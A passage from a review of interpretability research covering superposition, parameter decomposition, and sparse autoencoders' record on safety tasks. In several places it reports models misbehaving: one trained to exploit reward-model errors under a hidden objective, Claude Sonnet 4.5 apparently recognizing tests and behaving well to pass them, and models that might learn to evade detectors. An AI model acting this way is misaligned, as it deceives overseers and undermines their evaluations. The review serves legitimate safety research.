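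It is also unclear whether researchers should ignore interference weights. The model did not learn them for a purpose, but they do affect its outputs and may be a cause of adversarial examples. Olah and colleagues think they probably matter much less for alignment than real weights do, but are not fully convinced, and they present the whole note as preliminary. For now, knowing the latents explains some computations on particular inputs, but not the complete wiring of the larger network.

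### Why computing costs more than storing

The absolute-value experiment showed that neurons shared by several features can compute, but not how much they can compute. Dmitry Vaintrob, Jake Mendel and Kaarel Hänni began to work this out in *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, a lightly edited version of their private notes. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) turned part of those notes into proofs in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*.

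The main example has m features that are either 0 or 1, with at most a fixed number active at a time. The network has to compute whether both features in each pair are active. One neuron can do this for one pair, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 if both are active and 0 otherwise. Giving every pair its own neuron would take m(m − 1)/2 neurons.

The construction by Hänni and colleagues instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and gives it a bias of −1. A neuron connected to features 1, 2 and 5 fires if any two of them are active, so its firing doesn't identify which two. To detect 1 and 2 together, one can average all the neurons connected to both. If both features are active, every one of these neurons fires and the average is at least 1. If only 1 and 5 are active, only the neurons also connected to 5 fire. If one in 20 of the neurons has that connection, the average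 is 0.05, close to the correct value of 0.

The number of neurons this requires grows only as a power of log m. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, it grows roughly as √m by the paper's theorem, though the abstract gives the larger figure m^⅔. Both are far below m² for very large m, but the constants matter in practice, and the proof does not show that sharing neurons takes fewer of them at the size of current models. Shi and colleagues note that for a million features the factor log⁸ m is already about 25 billion. The bound also contains a factor of 1/ε², where ε is the allowed error. With an error of 0.1 and no other constants, this gives 2.5 trillion neurons, five times as many as using one for each of the 500 billion pairs.

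Hänni and colleagues also show that a successful linear probe is weaker evidence than it seems. A linear probe succeeds if some threshold separates the inputs that have a feature from those that don't. They prove that two features can both pass this test even though no MLP layer could make their combination, "both are present", pass it. To compute reliably, a network needs readouts that stay close to 0 or 1 on every input. They also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights already lets one read off, for every pair of features, whether both are present. Finding such a combination in a model's activations is therefore no evidence that the model uses it.

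In a deep network, small errors would build up from layer to layer. To limit this, the paper adds layers that round values back toward 0 and 1. It sketches a proof that, with these layers, a network of width d can imitate a sparse logical circuit of width about d^1.5 on all but a tiny share of inputs. Ignoring logarithms and constants, a network 10,000 neurons wide could run a circuit a million gates wide. This is the most precise version so far of the idea that a network simulates a larger one.

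A network can need many more neurons to compute features than to store them. If only a few features are active at a time, a layer can store N features in a width that grows as log N. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that, for a broad class of problems, computing N features takes at least on the order of √(N log N) neurons and N log N parameters.

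Computing with features takes more neurons than storing them because the weights have to specify which computation to do. Suppose a network has to rearrange a million features in a given order. There are 1,000,000! possible orders, so specifying one takes log₂(1,000,000!) ≈ 18.5 million bits. At 8 bits per parameter, the network needs at least 2.3 million parameters, which is a square matrix about 1,500 neurons wide. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that rearranges N features with about √N log N neurons when at most two features are active, so the lower bound is close to the best possible.

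This bound applies to networks that could be set to do any of a large number of tasks. A single task with a regular structure can need a much smaller network, which is why the pairs example can compute about m²/2 outputs with roughly √m neurons without breaking the bound. It always computes every pair, so the network doesn't have to encode which pairs to compute.

With this reservation, the result limits the size of the simulated network. The number of unrelated features a layer can compute grows at most about as fast as its number of parameters. Counting almost perpendicular directions therefore greatly overestimates how many features a model could use.

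### A disputed example

These constructions show what some set of weights can compute, but not what training produces. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) seemed to provide a trained example. The researchers trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 rarely active inputs. A network that gave 50 inputs a neuron each and ignored the rest would have an average squared error of 1/12 per active input. The trained network did better, apparently because it computed more functions than it had neurons. The researchers called this compressed computation and suspected that it might differ subtly from computation in superposition, since the solution seemed to depend less on sparsity than expected.

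Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The original network stored its inputs along 100 random directions in a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions. Two such directions typically have a dot product of about 0.03, so each input leaked slightly into the outputs for the others. The neurons had to deal with these leaks as well as compute the ReLUs. In effect, their target was

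y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M describes the leaks.

When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network did no better than one that ignores half of the inputs. When they trained a network with the leaks and then continued training without them, it lost its advantage immediately. Larger leaks increased the advantage until their typical size reached about 0.03. The experiments leave little doubt that the advantage depended on the leaks, though Bhagat and colleagues did not fully explain how the network uses them.

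A month later, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the leaks and changed the loss from the square of the error to its fourth power, which penalizes large errors more heavily relative to small ones. Suppose the network can either handle half of the inputs perfectly and make an error of 1 on the rest, or make the same error e on all of them. The second option has the lower average loss when e is below 0.71 with squared errors, and when e is below 0.84 with fourth powers.

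The new network handled all 100 inputs about equally well, and its loss was 28 times lower than a network that ignores half of them would have. Each input activates a particular set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 inputs. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activity produced by one input onto another input's neurons, the strongest output was always the one for the second input. They also replaced the weights with a version that used only this assignment of neurons to inputs and three numbers, which raised the loss by just 13%.

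This network is a convincing case of computation in superposition, and its sparse, overlapping sets of neurons resemble the construction by Hänni and colleagues. The original example remains unconvincing because it relied on the leaks. Stefan Heimersheim worked on all three papers, so he was partly correcting his own earlier work. The network also shows that storing features in superposition does not guarantee computing in superposition. When trained on squared error, the 2022 toy model stored extra features, but this network dropped half of its functions. Language models train on a different loss, and nobody knows whether it leads them to compute in superposition.

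### Splitting the weights

Braun and colleagues had built their network to test a different way of explaining computation. Instead of looking for directions in the activations, parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into parts that each do one job. It writes the full set of weights as a sum,

θ = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …,

where each component Pᵢ has an entry for every weight in the network.

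Attribution-based parameter decomposition, the version in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trains the components to meet three conditions. They must add up to the original weights. For each input, the method estimates how much each component affects the output, and the few most important ones must reproduce that output without the others. Each component should also be simple, meaning its matrices should have low rank. A transcoder is trained as a substitute for the layer, whereas this method splits the layer's own weights, so it has less room to find a different computation with the same outputs.

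In the 2022 toy model with five features in two dimensions, W has two rows and five columns. The method should find five components, each a matrix of the same size as W that contains a different one of its columns and zeros elsewhere. An input with only the third feature needs only the third component. Because there can be more components than dimensions, the method can in principle handle superposition, and Braun and colleagues used it to recover the known components. They also separated the 100 functions in their compressed network. Given the later findings, that separation is weaker evidence about computation in superposition than it first seemed, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use their own network as a better test.

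Olah and colleagues doubt that weights always add up in this way. In their example, a network must double two features stored in opposite directions along a single dimension. A single weight of 2 doubles both features. If each feature had its own component with a weight of 2, the components would add up to 4 instead of the correct 2. One can treat the shared weight as a single component that doubles both features, but in higher dimensions features can partly share weights, which makes it less clear where one component ends and another begins.

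The first method also required a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) developed stochastic parameter decomposition to address these problems. It splits each weight matrix into the simplest possible pieces and learns to predict which pieces the network needs for each input. It checks these predictions by weakening the other pieces by random amounts and requiring the output to stay the same. The method let them decompose somewhat larger networks, though still toy models.

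VPD, the Goodfire method that Linsefors cited against superposition in MLP layers, is a more recent approach of this kind. It found fewer active components than neurons, whereas one would expect more if those layers were simulating much larger ones. But VPD might have merged several mechanisms into one component, and for a real model there is no list of true mechanisms to check against.

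## Premise six: a list of features serves safety work

Elhage and colleagues hoped that a complete list of a model's features would let researchers rule out dangerous behavior. No dictionary has come close to complete, so researchers have asked whether incomplete ones help with smaller jobs, such as detecting a harmful request or changing how a model behaves. A dictionary takes a lot of compute to train, so it should do these jobs better than simple methods that don't need one.

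### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of this kind. They tried to tell from a model's activations whether a user wanted it to do something harmful. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and 4,046 harmful and harmless training prompts. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks (text meant to get around a model's safety training) to some harmful prompts. They also turned some harmful prompts into innocent ones, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. A final test set of 3,850 prompts came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training.

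The baseline was a linear probe on the residual stream. The researchers expected the probe to perform better on familiar prompts, because it learns directly from labeled examples. But a probe can pick up accidental differences between the two groups of prompts. A classifier that relies on a few latents, each standing for a real concept, should have less opportunity to do so, so they expected it to perform better on unfamiliar prompts.

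Instead, the linear probe generalized better, with nearly perfect results on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. Single latents could not even fit the training data. About 20 latents together could, and they also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set. Training the dictionary further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. These probes could draw on every latent at once, but they still did significantly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts. The dictionary had therefore lost some of the relevant information. Gemma may also have no single feature for harmful intent, so that a probe has to combine many features, but that would not explain why the probes trained on the reconstruction did worse.

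The probe succeeded even though Elhage and colleagues had warned that overlapping directions make simple similarity measures unreliable. A trained probe can avoid some of this interference. Suppose harmful intent lies along (1, 0) and an unrelated feature lies along (0.6, 0.8). A readout along (1, 0) picks up a false signal of 0.6 from each unit of the unrelated feature. A readout along (0.8, −0.6) picks up 0.8 from each unit of harmful intent and 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0 from the unrelated feature. In a crowded space, no direction is perpendicular to all the other features, but the probe only has to avoid the ones that cause errors in its training data. It could still fail on a feature that was missing from that data.

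The dictionary's latents did help the researchers notice that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. They removed these differences before the comparison, which may have helped the linear probe too. They thought they could probably have found the problem without a dictionary, given more time.

After this project, the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Smith and colleagues said the probing results alone would not have changed their plans. They also cited known problems such as absorption, and other groups' negative results on probing, steering and unlearning. They still expected the method to be useful in some situations but suspected that the field had invested too much in it.

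### 113 classification tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported another negative result in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether an athlete played basketball. They simulated someone who tries five standard kinds of classifier on a model's activations, picks the one that does best on validation data, and uses it on new examples. They then added classifiers based on latents to the options and checked whether the results improved.

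With plenty of balanced training data, the simulated user chose latents for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. An extra option can make results worse because the user may pick a classifier that did well on the validation data by luck. The researchers expected latents to be more useful under difficult conditions, so they reduced the number of training examples, sometimes to two, and made one answer much rarer than the other. The simulated user then chose latents for up to 40 tasks, but average performance still did not improve. Latents also did not outperform ordinary logistic regression when some of the training labels were wrong, and they often did worse on eight tasks where the test examples differed systematically from the training ones.

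Because people can read descriptions of latents, the researchers could investigate one of these failures. A classifier for the phrase "living room" used eight latents. One responded to mentions of living rooms, but another responded to objects and materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent improved the classifier on the changed examples, raising its AUC by 0.024. (AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.)

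The latents also seemed useful for finding mislabeled examples and accidental patterns in datasets, but simpler methods turned out to do about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that they repeatedly got promising results from sparse autoencoders, but the advantage disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

In at least one exception, Nguyen and colleagues found that latents made better classifiers for personal information. However, Google DeepMind's late-2025 essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* points out that the latents did worse than the alternative on English-only data.

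Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected to treating such experiments as tests of dictionaries. Marks expected that even a perfect dictionary might not produce classifiers that generalize better. In Marks's view, the experiments test whether depending on only a few concepts helps a classifier. Another reader of the Google DeepMind results added that a model's concept of harm might differ slightly from the benchmark's, in which case a latent that captured the model's concept exactly would lose to a probe trained on the benchmark's labels.

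These are good reasons not to infer from a poor score that a latent is wrong. They don't explain why probes trained on the reconstruction did worse, since those probes learned from the same labels as ordinary probes. And someone who wants to detect harmful requests should still use the linear probe, regardless of why it does better.

### Steering

Steering is a different test because it measures whether a direction changes what the model does. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for steering and detection on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 500 concepts for each of four layers. The concepts came from automatic labels for Gemma Scope's latents, so every concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it.

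In the steering test, a language model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

or 0 if any of the three scores was 0. A response with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and a fluent response that ignores the concept gets 0. The average results were:

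| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| One direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

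LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses few computing resources because it trains only a small addition to the model's weights. The "difference between averages" is the average activation vector for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it.

The harmonic mean is at least 1 when none of the three scores is 0, so the latents' average of 0.165 means that at most about one response in six avoided a zero. Steering with only one direction doesn't explain the low score, because the direction Wu and colleagues trained for both jobs scored more than three times as high.

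Poor labels explain much of the latents' weakness at detection. Choosing a latent using labeled examples instead of its own label raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, though a classifier that just counted words scored almost the same. Choosing latents this way didn't improve steering. Similarly, the linear probe was excellent at detection but very poor at steering, so a direction that is good for recognizing a concept isn't necessarily good for producing it.

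Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, narrowed the gap by choosing latents more carefully. They compared each latent's activity with the tags that users had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". They removed latents with little effect on the model's output and kept the 50 best-matching latent-tag pairs. For several forums, steering Gemma 2 9B with these latents came close to the LoRA score from AxBench. Steering still did worse than prompting. Random latents with their original labels did about as badly as Wu and colleagues had reported.

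The experiment shows that some latents steer well. But AxBench started from a concept and tested whether a latent could produce it, while Jørgensen and Hansen searched for the concepts that the latents matched best. Someone who needs to control a particular behavior can't choose the concept this way. The comparison with LoRA is also uncertain, because the LoRA score came from the original concepts. Prompting worked better with the new tags than with the old labels, and LoRA might have too.

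### Finding what nobody had named

Probes and trained steering directions need examples of a concept, so someone has to think of the concept first, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary without labels. Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026), argue that this explains the mixed record of sparse autoencoders. In their view, sparse autoencoders may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. They suggest uses in auditing and safety, and in the social and health sciences.

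*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-known test of discovery, an auditing game. The researchers trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Four teams who did not know about this objective then investigated the model. Three teams found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and tests of the model's behavior. The fourth team, which could prompt the model but did not have its weights or training data, did not find it.

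The game shows that people can uncover a hidden objective in a realistic language model, but it is weaker evidence that dictionaries help them do so. Marks later acknowledged that semantic search, which finds texts by their meaning, was a good baseline for the same task. Google DeepMind attributes this to the dataset the teams received. A small share of its documents were obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated search for those documents. A model that learned a bad objective by accident might have no such documents in its training data.

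In 2025, shortly before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model showed misaligned behavior in 0% of cases on the company's existing alignment tests, an unexpected improvement. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%.

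As part of the investigation, researchers compared latents at different stages of training, according to the system card in which Anthropic reports its safety tests. Some latents that had become more active responded to fake or suspicious content. But the most effective direction for changing the behavior came from a single pair of contrasting prompts rather than from a sparse autoencoder. The latents helped researchers identify the problem, and a simpler method worked better once they knew what it was, which fits the distinction that Peng and colleagues draw.

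The meaning of the 8% figure depends on what the subtraction removed. If the direction for evaluation awareness overlapped with directions related to misbehavior, subtracting it might have caused the misbehavior instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind's essay describes this as unlikely here but important to check.

Marks also thinks dictionaries can help remove a known concept when nobody has data that isolates it. In an earlier project, Marks and colleagues did this with a classifier like the one in *SAEBench*, which had learned to identify professions by gender. They read descriptions of the latents and removed the ones for gender, so they did not need examples in which gender and profession were unrelated. Other researchers later found that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than it seemed, but still thinks the approach could help with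 harder cases, such as a model that tells people what they believe instead of what it believes, when the training data does not distinguish the two. One reader doubted that such cases would arise often, because researchers could put the same effort into creating the missing data.

### The case for pragmatic interpretability

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind drew a broader conclusion from these results and announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now starts from a specific safety problem and chooses a task on current models to measure its progress. It tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and develops more complicated ones only if those fail.

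The team's own experience with sparse autoencoders is a large part of the argument. It spent much of 2024 designing autoencoders that reconstructed activations better with fewer latents. Looking back, the researchers could not say how much reconstruction error was acceptable or what reducing it would let anyone do. They had learned much more from tasks such as detecting harmful requests. They also note that the work on Sonnet 4.5 succeeded even though Anthropic's researchers understood the model very incompletely.

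Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025, summarized Nanda as believing that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". The essay is more cautious, saying that ambitious reverse-engineering should continue as one approach among several, but that researchers should judge it by what it achieves on tasks.

One reader objected that choosing projects this way steers people away from important science. Newton and Darwin could hardly have explained in advance how their theories would change the world, and they would have done even worse if they had considered only plans likely to pay off within ten years. The essay accepts that open-ended research may produce the largest breakthroughs, and members of the team disagree about how much of it the field needs. The team argues that many researchers already prefer such work, so one more person would probably do more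 good on a practical problem.

### The case for ambitious interpretability

A few days later, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the goal of fully understanding neural networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares practical methods to finding a bug by printing a few values from a program, and full understanding to using a debugger. When researchers suspect a model of scheming, for example, its behavior may fit several explanations, and examining the mechanism could show which is right. Gao also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail on a new kind of model.

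Gao disagrees that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a model's activations with values predicted from their explanations and measure how much worse the model performs. They can also remove everything outside a proposed circuit and check whether the behavior remains. Gao says every existing method scores zero on the strictest of these tests, so researchers use weaker tests and try to work up to the stricter ones.

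Gao compares two explanations of simple behaviors as evidence of progress. In 2022, researchers explained how GPT-2 identifies who receives an object in a sentence, using a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit contained over 1,500 channels. Gao's team has explained behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the team trained new models designed to have simple circuits, whereas the earlier circuit came from an ordinary model. Gao thinks it should be possible to extend the method to existing models, and that a realistic next goal is a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, from 2018.

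A critic replied that no person could hold all the details of a large model in mind. Even answering a single question with certainty, the critic argued, would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that would make the answer wrong. If researchers settled for strong but incomplete arguments instead, the critic did not see why the work should still be called ambitious.

Another reader defended the ambitious approach by arguing that if developers train a model until a detector stops finding bad intentions, the model may have learned to hide them. Using the detector to choose between finished models creates the same pressure more slowly. Someone who understood the mechanism could correct the cause instead. This seems the strongest argument for deeper understanding, because the near-perfect linear probes in the Google DeepMind study were tested on new jailbreaks but not on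 a model trained to evade the probes.

The two sides disagree less about sparse autoencoders than about how long deeper understanding will take and whether simple methods will keep working until then. Gao led the work on OpenAI's 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4, but the ambitious program now relies mainly on models trained to have few connections. In 2026, Barez and colleagues listed the pragmatic and ambitious approaches among six orientations in the field. They considered it unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the crucial failures that behavioral tests miss.

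### The safety claims that still have defenders

None of these researchers argues that a sparse dictionary will list a model's features completely enough to show what the model never does. Marks calls this plan "enumerative safety" and thinks people who supported sparse autoencoders because of it should now change their minds considerably. Marks never relied on the plan, and expected that if interpretability was going to be useful, a vague and approximate kind would already be useful. Gao still defends the larger aim of understanding a model completely, but not the idea that a dictionary of an ordinary model's activations will achieve it.

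The claim with the most support is that a dictionary can reveal problems nobody had thought to test for. Peng and colleagues give this as the main reason to use sparse autoencoders, and Nanda's team still recommends them for this purpose. Marks agrees that such discoveries matter but attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to them. This claim is also much weaker than the original one. A suspicious latent gives researchers something to investigate, but finding none does not show that the model is safe, since another dictionary might contain one.

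## Whether the toy model misdirected the research

Critics of sparse autoencoder research object to what researchers concluded from the 2022 experiments and did next, but rarely dispute the experiments themselves. They argue that the experimenters supplied the toy models with the kind of features they hoped to find in real models, and that the result made one hypothesis look established. They also argue that the result led researchers to pursue accurate reconstruction instead of understanding and drew effort away from other approaches.

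### Features that the experimenters supplied

Elhage and colleagues chose the toy model's features themselves. This was not circular, because they were studying how many features a network would store, not what features are. It becomes a problem when someone treats the chosen features as a description of what a language model contains.

In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued that much of the field was relying on two assumptions that could be wrong. The first is that networks represent everything as directions. Smith accepted that they represent many things this way, but doubted that they represent everything this way. The second is that each direction stands for something a person can understand in isolation. A long enough catalog of features would describe a whole model only if both assumptions were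 true. Smith wasn't sure how many researchers would defend them, but thought that the plan to check a model's safety feature by feature relied on them.

Smith gives two examples of what a catalog could miss. The first is the variable that counts repetitions in a program's loop. Its role is simple, but it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, so someone who looked only at those would struggle to interpret it. The second is a chess program that chooses one move over another because of a search 200 moves deep. The program's behavior reflects the knowledge that the move is better, but no single part of the program may contain the reason. Smith, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, calls this a tacit representation. A model could likewise act as if it had a goal without having a feature for it.

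The evidence on intermediate variables is mixed. Attribution graphs have revealed some of them in Claude 3.5 Haiku, such as the latent for a 6 and a 9 in an addition, so a dictionary can contain them. But the researchers misread that latent when they looked only at ordinary text, the kind of mistake Smith had warned about. The chess example shows that tacit knowledge is possible, but it is weaker evidence about language models, since Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in their weights. It doesn't show that language models have dangerous goals in the form of tacit knowledge.

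### How a possibility became a premise

Elhage and colleagues presented their experiment as a first test of the superposition hypothesis. If networks could not store extra features, people could have dismissed the hypothesis. Networks could store them, so the researchers concluded that superposition "may also occur in practice". They warned against settling on a definition of "feature" too early, citing a book by Lakatos on how definitions change during research. They also named alternatives to dictionaries, including training models without superposition.

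Later accounts sometimes left out these reservations. Greenspan and colleagues, for example, write that researchers "empirically verified" a hypothesis about features in a toy setting, although that setting could not show whether language models have sparse, linear features.

Smith thinks the belief spread in large part because the autoencoders seemed to be "magically" finding interpretable directions, which looked like confirmation of the theory. Smith also calls the episode good science, because the theory implied that a method should work and then it did. Becoming more confident in the theory was reasonable in 2023, but the confirmation looks weaker now that researchers have found similarly interpretable latents in random networks.

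In a later review of the essay, Smith recalls that the strong view was extremely widespread, though people rarely stated it, and says it has since become much less common. Smith now thinks the title should have said that the hypothesis *is* wrong. These recollections come from a critic who feels vindicated, but Smith worked on sparse autoencoders and saw the change from inside the field.

### Casper's ten predictions

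Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, had a more practical complaint. In early May 2024 he predicted what Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders would contain. The paper was *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the study of Claude 3 Sonnet, and he scored it on the day it came out in Casper (2024), *EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May*. Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, a page for a prediction market, gives the full list:

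| Prediction | Probability | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| People inspect the inputs that activate latents | 99% | Yes |
| Researchers turn hand-picked latents up or down | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked example shows a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Researchers find and fix a harmful behavior present in the dictionary's training data | 25% | No |
| Fine-tuning through latents beats methods such as LoRA | 20% | No |
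| A model loses unforeseen harmful abilities when it runs through the autoencoder | 20% | No |
| High reconstruction error reveals unusual inputs | 15% | No |
| Researchers train a model to withstand disturbances to its latents | 10% | No |
| Researchers fix a new bug absent from the training data | 5% | No |
| Researchers make arbitrary edits, not ones chosen to suit the latents | 5% | No |

Casper gave each result a probability p, then added 1 − p points if the paper achieved it and subtracted p points if it did not. The total was −0.74, and he concluded that the paper had fallen short of his expectations.

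The paper fell only slightly short of Casper's expectations. Its score of −0.74 is the number of results it achieved (3) minus the number he expected (3.74). If the seven unlikely results were independent, his probabilities gave about a one in three chance that the paper would achieve none of them.

The pattern in the table is more informative than the score. Casper was right to expect demonstrations and to doubt that the paper would show dictionaries outperforming other methods at useful tasks. He objected that the researchers had chosen edits to suit the latents they found and had not compared them with other ways of changing a model. In later comparisons, dictionaries mostly did worse than simple methods, which supports his objection.

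Traders in the prediction market bet on whether researchers would achieve at least eight of the ten results within a year, on a model about as capable as Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers had already achieved three, so they needed five of the other seven. The market resolved to "no" in June 2025, after its creator presumed that they had fallen short and invited objections. That outcome is consistent with zero to four further successes.

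Casper also worried that Anthropic's publicity made interpretability seem more advanced than it was. He linked this to a policy memo which said that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem. A reader blamed the memo's author, the investment firm a16z, because Anthropic had said that much remained to be done. Casper largely agreed, but thought that claims such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" contributed to the misunderstanding. His complaint is about how Anthropic presented its dictionaries in 2024, and it doesn't apply to the toy models paper, which said plainly how little might carry over.

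### Reconstruction and understanding

The charge that researchers rewarded reconstruction instead of understanding applies to much of the work from 2024. Reconstruction error turned out to be a poor guide to the other qualities they wanted in a dictionary, and Korznikov and colleagues found that some alternative measures were little better.

The toy network also had to reproduce its input, but it was only partly responsible for misdirecting the research. Researchers who borrowed dictionary learning from Olshausen and Field would have adopted the same objective anyway, and "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) studied computation as well as storage.

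Smith's objection would remain even if the reconstruction were perfect. Smith argues, in the spirit of Wittgenstein, that the meaning of a feature is its use in the network. When Smith studied how small Pythia models handle relative clauses, several latents seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. But the texts that most strongly activated these latents suggested narrower meanings, so a description based on those texts would have missed the latents' grammatical role. Finding a latent for Arabic also does not explain how a model recognizes Arabic. The latent might respond to the alphabet alone or also to grammar, and researchers would have to trace its inputs to find out.

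*Priors in Time* shares this concern and argues that researchers should choose an interpretability method that suits the behavior they want to explain. Sparse autoencoders rely on strong assumptions about how a model organizes concepts, and reconstructing the model's activations more accurately does not show whether those assumptions suit the behavior.

### The case for repeating the path

Greenspan and colleagues nevertheless present the path from toy model to sparse autoencoder as one to follow again. They say sparse autoencoders entered mainstream interpretability research less than a year after the toy models paper, and they credit this speed to close contact between theory and experiment, ideas borrowed from applied mathematics, clear goals, and a method that required little enough computation to apply to large models.

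Researchers also used the tools to find weaknesses in the theory that led to them. Engels and colleagues found circular representations of the days of the week by grouping the latents of sparse autoencoders, and researchers learned about absorption by studying trained dictionaries. Without the tools, it would have been much harder to test the claim that a language model consists of sparse features.

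Greenspan and colleagues call the linear representation hypothesis "at best a useful approximation" and note that "feature" means different things at different stages. In the toy model, a feature is a known property of the input, while in a sparse autoencoder it is a direction that helps to reconstruct activations, and the two are not guaranteed to match. They add that people might not understand a direction that has a single meaning, but might understand a unit with several meanings in context. For their own program, they want a definition of "feature" that does not depend on linearity.

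Their case study shows that this line of research was fast and productive. It does not fully answer the charge that the toy model misdirected the research, because it follows only this line and does not estimate what others would have produced with the same effort.

### How researchers divided their effort

In 2024 Smith wrote that the search for linear features had become the dominant paradigm in mechanistic interpretability and took up "quite a large pool" of its talent and resources. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, remembers a surge of interest in sparse autoencoders during 2023 and especially 2024. He attributes much of it to Neel Nanda's charisma and to the many young researchers Nanda was mentoring. If he is right, the toy model may explain why the method existed but not why so many people worked on it.

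Both accounts are impressions from people who worked in the field, and neither includes figures for researchers, papers or money. Google DeepMind's admission that it spent much of 2024 improving autoencoders is firmer evidence, but it covers only one team. Even an accurate count would not show whether the toy model misdirected the research, because that also depends on what the researchers would otherwise have done. Some might have built readable models, and others might not have joined the field.

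Casper, posting as scasper, instead accused AI safety researchers of creating "generational confusion and insularity" through their work on superposition. He thought they were repeating work in isolation from other researchers. The toy models paper is a poor example of this, since it discusses its connections to compressed sensing, neuroscience and disentanglement, an older line of research on separating the factors behind data. But later researchers may not have made good use of that related work.

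Researchers soon acknowledged the problems. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, discuss the limits of sparse dictionaries and consider models built to be readable as an alternative. Their co-authors include Casper, several researchers from Anthropic, and Martin Wattenberg, who had co-written the toy models paper. By June 2025, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* had reported pessimism about the method after two large evaluations gave negative results. Garriga-Alonso considers the loss of interest an overcorrection and hopes for better autoencoders, perhaps based on a different model of how networks represent concepts.

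### Early attempts at readable models

The most obvious alternative to decoding a finished model is to train one that is easier to read. Anthropic tried this before the toy models paper appeared. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues replaced the usual activation function in the MLP layers with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x).

The softmax gives each neuron a share between 0 and 1, and the shares add up to 1. If three neurons have the values 4, 0 and 0, the first gets a share of 0.96 and keeps a value of about 3.9. If all three have the value 2, each gets a share of one third and shrinks to 0.67. A signal on one neuron therefore shrinks much less than one spread over several, which encourages the network to give each feature its own neuron.

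In blind tests, people could quickly find a clear explanation for about 60% of neurons, compared with 35% in ordinary models, though the gain was smaller in the largest models. The change initially made the models perform like ones 30 to 50% smaller. An extra normalization step fixed this, but it also scaled weak, spread-out signals back up. The researchers found evidence that some features were still in superposition, hidden by their small size.

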